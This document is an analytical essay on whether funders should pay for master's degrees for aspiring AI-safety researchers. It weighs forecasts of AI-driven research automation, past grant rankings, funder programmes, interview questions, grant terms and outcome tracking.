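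A fixed yearly rate also assumes that research loses value smoothly. If AI systems took over most research within a year or two, the value of a new graduate's work could fall suddenly.

### Finishing a degree in 2028 or 2029

Someone who applies for a grant in late 2026 would usually start her course in autumn 2027 and finish in 2028 if it lasted one year or 2029 if it lasted two. The longer course delays her career and any recruits' careers by about a year, which cuts the gain in the example from 0.40 to 0.32. Several forecasters now expect AI systems to overtake the best human researchers before she would graduate from either course.

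Much of the recent alarm comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying the AI company from the inside. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. It found that most of this help came from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this.

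Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

#### The fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, responded to METR within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

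They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Other simple extrapolations give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match their reading of METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. The discrepancy is probably due partly to alarmingly fast progress and partly to an unreliable model. The group published quickly and says the modelling may contain errors.

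Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* is more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. If the mathematics graduate takes the one-year degree, she will be about halfway through it by then.

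If the AI Futures Project is right, a 20 per cent discount is far too low for ordinary technical research, because by the time she wrote her thesis an AI system would design and run experiments better than she could. Even slower AI progress would badly weaken the case for the grant. If human safety research stayed useful only until late 2030, she would have worked for two years by then. Her work would be worth 1.15 discounted years instead of 2.86, and the total gain from the grant would fall to 0.14 discounted years, at a cost of about $640,000 per discounted year.

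The result is worse still if she could have started work in year 1. Without the degree, she would have a 20 per cent chance of three useful years, or 0.39 expected discounted years. With the degree, she would have a 30 per cent chance of two useful years, or 0.35, and her recruits would add less than 0.03. The grant would slightly reduce the amount of safety research, even though it raised her chance of a safety career by half.

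People would still have to decide what the AI researchers should work on, whether to trust their results, and whether a company should release what they build. Governments would need staff who understood the technology well enough to regulate it. But most of these jobs require experience or authority that a new graduate doesn't have and would have little time to acquire. A funder that expects this future should prefer people who can be useful in 2027.

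#### The slow forecasts

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with clear answers. It uses records of AI performance on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The length of task OpenAI's systems could manage also grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

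These records don't contradict METR's main finding. A researcher with many AI agents, each reliable for 16 minutes, could work much faster while still planning the project and checking the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes something like this at OpenAI, whose research organisation logged 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, though the agents rarely did high-level planning. The disagreement is about whether AI systems will soon do the planning and checking as well. Data from inside the companies makes the case for slow progress stronger than it was a year ago, but a few months of slow growth can't rule out a sudden improvement.

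If the slow view is right, the mathematics graduate could have a full ten-year career, and a discount of 10 or 20 per cent would be reasonable. AI tools might even justify a lower rate by letting her do more research in 2029 than she could today. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR got that figure from informal polls and interviews, and the company's overall progress only doubled, so the true gain is probably much smaller. Experienced researchers would have the same tools and may well get more out of them.

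Even in this slower future, agents would write much of the code and run many of the experiments, so employers would pay her mainly to choose good questions and notice when an agent's result was wrong. Courses in statistics and machine learning would help her spot errors, but choosing questions would matter more than it does now, which is another reason to prefer a degree with a substantial thesis.

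#### Combining the forecasts

A funder can weight the forecasts by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose it gives a 40 per cent chance that human research will be worthless by the time the student graduates, and a 60 per cent chance that the original example holds. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 discounted years, at a cost of $375,000 per discounted year. If it also applies a 10 per cent discount in the slower future, the gain rises to 0.46 and the cost falls to $196,000. So a funder can take the fast forecasts seriously and still value the grant more highly than in the original example, provided it expects later research to keep most of its value if those forecasts are wrong.

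(CAIS's modellers justified their 20 per cent mainly by the growth of research areas, so adding a separate chance of sudden automation doesn't count the same risk twice. A funder that has already raised its discount because of short timelines shouldn't do both.)

The forecasts may soon change. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the arguments as hotly contested, and reports that most people in the field still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. The AI Futures forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did slow development, the mathematics graduate would have more time to become useful, and the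 discount on her later work should fall.

*Quickly, There's No Time* proposes a test that suits this uncertainty, which is that a good plan has to work whether or not superhuman AI arrives in 2027. A master's that starts in autumn 2027 mostly fails if it does arrive then, because the student would produce little safety research before late 2028. She could contribute sooner by working on a safety project before the course begins, or by joining a professor's current research in her first term. A stipend or fellowship that starts in early 2027 does better if AI progress is fast, and can also do well if progress is slow, since the recipient can still take a degree later.

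## Judging an application and setting the terms

Funders usually score applications by judgement and fund the best ones until the money runs out. They rarely estimate research years for each applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how the fund chose grants in August 2023. A manager studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above its funding bar.

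The bar depended on donations. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. A student whose application averaged 2.6 would have been funded in June 2023 but not in August. Zhang and colleagues report that the bar peaked around September 2023 and later fell to about where it had been at the start of that year. They add that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought such grants were more likely to be outstanding successes than ones everybody mildly liked.

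### Where degrees came in the ranking

Two managers published invented grants, based on real applications, to show donors what more money would buy. They ranked six months of applications by average score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it could support them. They then picked applications at random from each group and blended them.

| Six-month budget needed | Funding bar | Invented grant | Cost |
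|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for someone with a machine-learning PhD to work on interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent machine-learning master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher | $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to change research area, after an earlier training grant achieved little | $85,000 |
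| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Extra funding for a master's in philosophy at a renowned university | $12,000 |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A master's in conflict and security, concentrating on AI and geopolitics | $75,000 |

Both master's degrees were in the lowest group, which the fund would have supported only if it had set its bar lower than ever before. One cost less than a sixth as much as the other, so price probably wasn't the main objection.

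This is weak evidence against machine-learning degrees, though. Neither master's was in machine learning, and the managers gave few details about the invented applicants, even though an applicant's quality strongly affected real decisions. The managers also scored carefully only near the bar, so the order of applications far below it means little. The ranking suggests that the fund preferred to pay people who could already do research, but someone still had to teach them, and the people in the top two rows had already finished their degrees. The fund also paid for one real master's, Gabriel Mukobi's at Stanford, with a grant that began in September 2023, when the bar was near its peak.

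Linchuan Zhang, one of the two managers, described a common kind of applicant close to the bar as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who had joined a reading group or something similar and was above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought the median applicant of this kind would score a bit below 2.5. The mathematics graduate is much like these applicants, but she wants tuition, while most of them wanted a stipend to study or do research independently.

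In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another invented list, this time of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Two were for doctorates and none was for a master's. One doctoral applicant wanted $40,000 towards a year of research on biotechnology risks and already had part of the money. The other wanted $175,000 for three years' work on making AI systems predictable. The fund didn't say which grants it had accepted, so the list shows only that applications for doctoral study could come close to the funding threshold.

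### What funders support in 2026

Our applicant can no longer apply to this fund. In August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced that the managers were leaving for other work, partly because many more funders now make grants of this kind. They are giving about $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors use the same evaluators. Another $0.9 million will go to a successor fund, the Transformative AI Fund.

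The successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, might consider funding a master's. Its scope includes training for researchers, its grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, and it has no stated rule on degrees. But when EA Funds launched it, they argued that the field has plenty of ways to develop people and too few organisations to employ them, and gave a PhD as an example of the "safer options" people choose when money arrives too late. An applicant would probably find it hard to persuade the fund to support a taught master's.

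Coefficient Giving looks more promising. The first example applicant in its *Career development and transition funding* is a final-year undergraduate who wants to take a master's or PhD in machine learning and then do technical safety research. Graduate study was even more central in 2020, when Open Philanthropy's *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future* described it as the programme's primary use. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists about $7.5 million of these career grants for 2022 to 2025, but doesn't give the share spent on degrees. Putz, who worked on the programme, explained that its grants are one-off by default and mostly last less than a year, with PhDs the main exception. A two-year master's would therefore be an unusually long commitment.

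BlueDot, the course provider, takes nearly the opposite view and generally won't pay for a master's or PhD, because it thinks most people have a more direct route to useful work. Applicants can argue that they are exceptions. Its *Career Transition Grants* programme offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity, and the 84 grants so far average about $63,000. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed career applications jointly with BlueDot but kept the final decision. BlueDot staff may therefore have assessed some requests for degree funding, which their own programme usually refuses.

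Alexandra Souly, a past Coefficient Giving recipient, resembles the mathematics graduate more closely than Mukobi does. She was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a BlueDot course. The grant let her leave her job, spend a summer preparing, and take a machine-learning master's at University College London. There she worked with PhD students on research into how AI agents cooperate, and co-wrote a workshop paper. She then interned at Berkeley, where she helped write a widely used test of whether people can trick AI models into giving harmful answers. She went on to join the UK AI Security Institute when it was new.

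Souly's career shows that this route can work for an engineer. But Coefficient Giving chose her as a success story and doesn't report how many funded master's students did less well. It credits her with research she did alongside the course, and doesn't mention her getting any classmates interested in AI safety.

### Six questions for the applicant

A funder can save time by asking first whether the applicant needs a degree, then whether she needs the funder's money, and only then whether her plan is good.

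| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can't you do now? | "I can build models, but I've never taken a research question from idea to finished result." | "I need a stronger background in AI." | Look at recent work and set a short paid task |
| Why wouldn't a fellowship or job teach you that? | She applied to several and can say how far she got, or she needs a master's for a particular PhD | "Fellowships are too competitive." | Read the feedback and the PhD's entry rules |
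| What will you do if we refuse? | A plan with dates and figures | "I haven't thought about it." | Ask about loans, scholarships and deposits |
| Who will supervise you, and on what? | A named person has agreed, and the topic fits their research | A list of famous professors | Email the supervisor |
| What have you organised before? | A group that kept meeting after she left | "I'm passionate about building communities." | Talk to someone who attended |
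| What comes after the degree? | A few specific posts or PhD groups, and what each requires | "A job at a leading AI company." | Ask someone who hires for those posts |

Applicants may not know what they lack, so the funder should look at their work as well as ask them. BlueDot wants evidence of recent action and accepts strong work from other fields. A funder would learn more from a four-hour task, such as reproducing one result from a paper, than from a transcript. An applicant who does the task easily probably doesn't need a year of courses, and one who can't start it could try a cheap online course before anyone pays for a degree.

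Few people need a master's to get into a fellowship. Pivotal Research has accepted first-year undergraduates and professionals without degrees onto its nine-week programme, and OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* selects on research ability and technical judgement. Rejection is weak evidence that someone needs the degree, because places are so scarce. An applicant who reached two final rounds and was told both times that she lacked research experience has a much better case than one who never applied to a fellowship.

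The question about refusal is the easiest to answer dishonestly, because applicants can guess that "I'd go anyway" will count against them. Coefficient Giving looks for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding would heavily restrict them, for instance by limiting their research topic. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support. BlueDot is more lenient, asking whether money would make the move earlier, more focused or more ambitious. Bryce Cai, another of Coefficient Giving's recipients, estimated that without his grant he would have entered AI safety several months later. A funder should welcome such a modest answer and value the grant accordingly.

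Facts are more reliable than predictions here, so the funder can ask whether the applicant has accepted her place, paid a deposit or applied for a loan, and what support her family has offered. It doesn't need to see her parents' bank statements.

Many taught courses don't assign supervisors until the year has begun, so the funder should accept an email from a professor who is willing in principle to supervise the applicant. The funder could ask how many other students that professor will supervise and how often the professor will meet the applicant. It shouldn't insist on a safety thesis if that would mean worse supervision.

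An applicant with no organising experience may still deserve funding for the degree. In that case the funder should drop the reading group from the agreement, because she would otherwise have to learn to run one during a demanding course.

Plans for after the degree often change, so the funder should judge how well the applicant reasons about them. Cai intended to work through introductory research projects, but instead took an internship testing AI systems' biological abilities, which led to a full-time job. The funder should also ask what the applicant would do if AI systems took over much ordinary research before she graduated.

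Coefficient Giving asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and transcripts. Nobody could answer all six questions properly in 500 words. A funder could learn more from a half-hour call, two emails and a look at the applicant's work. This might take three hours, which is little effort for a grant of tens of thousands of dollars.

### How much to pay, and when

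Paying the full cost lets someone with no savings take the degree without spending the autumn looking for the rest of the money. Paying half lets the funder support twice as many people and shows whether an applicant has other money, because she can enrol only if she finds the other half. For a British student at Cambridge, a grant of £17,300 plus the full government loan would leave about £4,100 to find. An overseas student couldn't get that loan, so the same offer might be useless to her. The Long-Term Future Fund fairly regularly offered applicants less than they asked for, but found that a 20 per cent cut often made the grant unattractive compared with the applicants' other options.

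A loan could make the money go further. If 60 per cent of borrowers eventually repaid an $88,500 loan in full and the rest repaid nothing, each student would cost the funder $35,400 on average. Safety funders have some experience of repayable money. In early 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund expected up to $220,000 back from about $1.65 million of grants, though it didn't connect this with degrees. But debt pushes graduates towards the best-paid job, which is often what the funder wants to avoid. The funder could collect repayments only from graduates who earn above a certain amount, but then it would have to check incomes for years, which is a lot of administration for one or two students a year. Some countries may also require a lender's licence.

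Paying the grant term by term limits the funder's loss if a student leaves. Coefficient Giving asks recipients to report other income and changes in enrolment, and may adjust the grant. BlueDot takes back unspent money if someone finds a full-time job. But a student may need cash before term starts, for a deposit on a room or to show immigration officials that she can support herself. She may also hide a bad term if she thinks the next payment depends on it. The funder could promise the whole year's money in writing and stop paying only if she leaves the course. BlueDot's weekly progress reports make sense for independent work, but on a taught degree a one-page report each term is enough.

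For a student who will enrol anyway, a small top-up is usually better value than full tuition. Zhang and colleagues describe a researcher who found most of a year's funding elsewhere while the Long-Term Future Fund was assessing the application, so the fund paid only the missing $17,000. Coefficient Giving paid for Robi Rahman to spend four months on part-time study and internships while he finished a data science master's at Harvard. He later worked at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Granted AI lists a £10,355 grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk towards a doctorate (DPhil) in engineering science, far less than several years of study would cost.

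Top-ups have two drawbacks. They favour people who already have most of the money, and the funder can't easily tell whether the student used the hours it freed up well. The funder can at least ask which paid job the student will give up and how many hours a week that job takes.

### Conditions on what the student does

Tuition and organising are easier to manage as separate grants. At £20 an hour, the mathematics graduate's 90 hours of organising would cost £1,800. If she stopped after a term, she would lose the unpaid part of the £1,800 but keep her place on the course. The funder would also know how much it was paying for recruiting, and could offer the same sum to a student who needed no help with fees.

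Separate money is available for this. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* directs university groups to a separate application page, and BlueDot offers rapid grants of up to $20,000 that can pay for an event. In an earlier announcement, BlueDot said it wanted to see work already under way and a specific cost holding it back. The main objections to separate pay are that it adds paperwork and that visa rules may restrict paid work by foreign students. A student would still need to tell classmates about the money.

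A funder might also require the student to work in AI safety after the degree, for example by asking her to repay $60,000 unless she does so for two years. This would discourage people who pretend to be interested in safety to get a free degree. It would also protect donors, who gave money for safety research and might otherwise pay to train an engineer for a capabilities team.

But the condition would penalize students for being honest about a change of mind. Halfway through the year, a student might decide that she is poor at research, or that the arguments for worrying about AI are mistaken, and she would owe $60,000 if she acted on that conclusion. Many people in that position would keep quiet and take a safety job they no longer believed in, taking up a mentor's time and filling a post that someone else wanted. Others would want a safety job but fail to get one because hundreds of people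 had applied. The funder would also have to decide what counts as safety work, including whether a safety team at a company building more powerful models qualifies. A student who thought such a team did harm could feel pressure to join it anyway.

The funder would do better to ask the applicant what she intends now and agree to talk again before she graduates, with no penalty if she has changed her mind. Some students will take the free degree and leave the field. The funder can reduce that risk by choosing people who have already given something up for safety work, which is better evidence of commitment than a promise in exchange for tuition.

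### Two applicants

A Brazilian engineer has spent seven years building fraud-detection systems at a bank and leads a team of six. He has an offer for a one-year machine-learning master's at Cambridge, which would cost him $88,500. He has won a $15,000 scholarship and saved $10,000, so he asks for the remaining $63,500.

He can build reliable systems but has never finished a piece of research. He reproduced a paper on catching AI agents that hide what they are doing in his spare time, and he sends the code. He reached the final round of two fellowships, and both told him he lacked research experience. The PhD group he wants to join admits only people with a master's, which the funder confirms on the university's website. If the funder refuses, he will stay at the bank and apply again next year. A professor confirms by email that she will supervise a thesis on monitoring AI agents and that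 he can join her group's online meetings from January 2027. The machine-learning meet-up he started in São Paulo still runs without him. After the degree he would start the PhD. If AI progress made that look too slow, he would instead apply for jobs overseeing AI systems, where experience of running a team would help.

The funder approves the grant. It pays his fees to the university and covers his living costs each term, with no conditions on his later work or on organising. To match the $120,000 research stipend in the earlier comparison, the grant would have to raise his chance of a ten-year safety career by 18 or 19 percentage points, not counting anyone he recruits. An increase that large is plausible for someone held back by an entry rule and a missing research record, but it is still a guess.

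The mathematics graduate, who is British, asks for the full £34,600. She says she needs a stronger background in machine learning, but she trains and debugs a small model without trouble in the four-hour task. She hasn't applied to any fellowships. If the funder refuses, she will go to Cambridge anyway and cover the last of the cost by tutoring. She has written to three well-known professors and none has replied. She helped run a chess club at university, which is some evidence that she can organise a reading group. She wants a research job at a safety organisation but can't name one that hires people straight from a taught master's.

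The funder turns her down, explaining that it found no skill she could learn only on this course and that its money wouldn't change whether she went. It suggests that she apply to ARENA and a part-time course. If she enrols and a professor agrees to supervise a substantial thesis, she can ask for £5,400 to replace the tutoring. The funder's letter should make clear that she may be just as able as the engineer.

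### What to record afterwards

The funder should time its follow-ups from the date of its decision, so that it compares funded and rejected applicants at the same time. If it decides in early 2027, it would follow up in early 2028, 2030 and 2032.

| Years after the decision | Funded students | Applicants who narrowly missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether they enrolled, who else paid, hours of paid work, supervisor and thesis topic | Whether they enrolled anyway, where, and who paid; otherwise, what they did instead |
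| 3 | Job or PhD, share of time spent on safety, finished research, debt, and job offers they turned down | The same |
| 5 | Whether they still work on safety, choose their own research questions or supervise others | The same |

If a student organised a group, the funder should also record whether it still meets and how many classmates changed their thesis topic or job.

Many people won't reply. Only 46 per cent of former participants from the first four MATS programmes answered the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, and rejected applicants have less reason to help. The funder could use the application form to ask everyone for permission to contact them later, before anybody knows the result, and pay people $50 for a five-minute survey. It can look up public job profiles for those who don't answer. It should also decide in advance what counts as a safety job, or it will be tempted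 to include every funded student who gets a respectable job.

EA Funds plans quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund's grants, and BlueDot asks for a report when each grant ends and sometimes a later follow-up. Both cover only people who received funding, but including applicants who narrowly missed out would add little expense. If several funders asked the same questions, they could pool their results until they had enough cases to compare careers.

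Enrolment is much easier to learn about. If eight of ten applicants who narrowly missed out on funding took the degree anyway, the true rate among similar applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. Even that rough estimate, available within a year, would be a good reason to offer similar applicants in future a top-up instead of full tuition.
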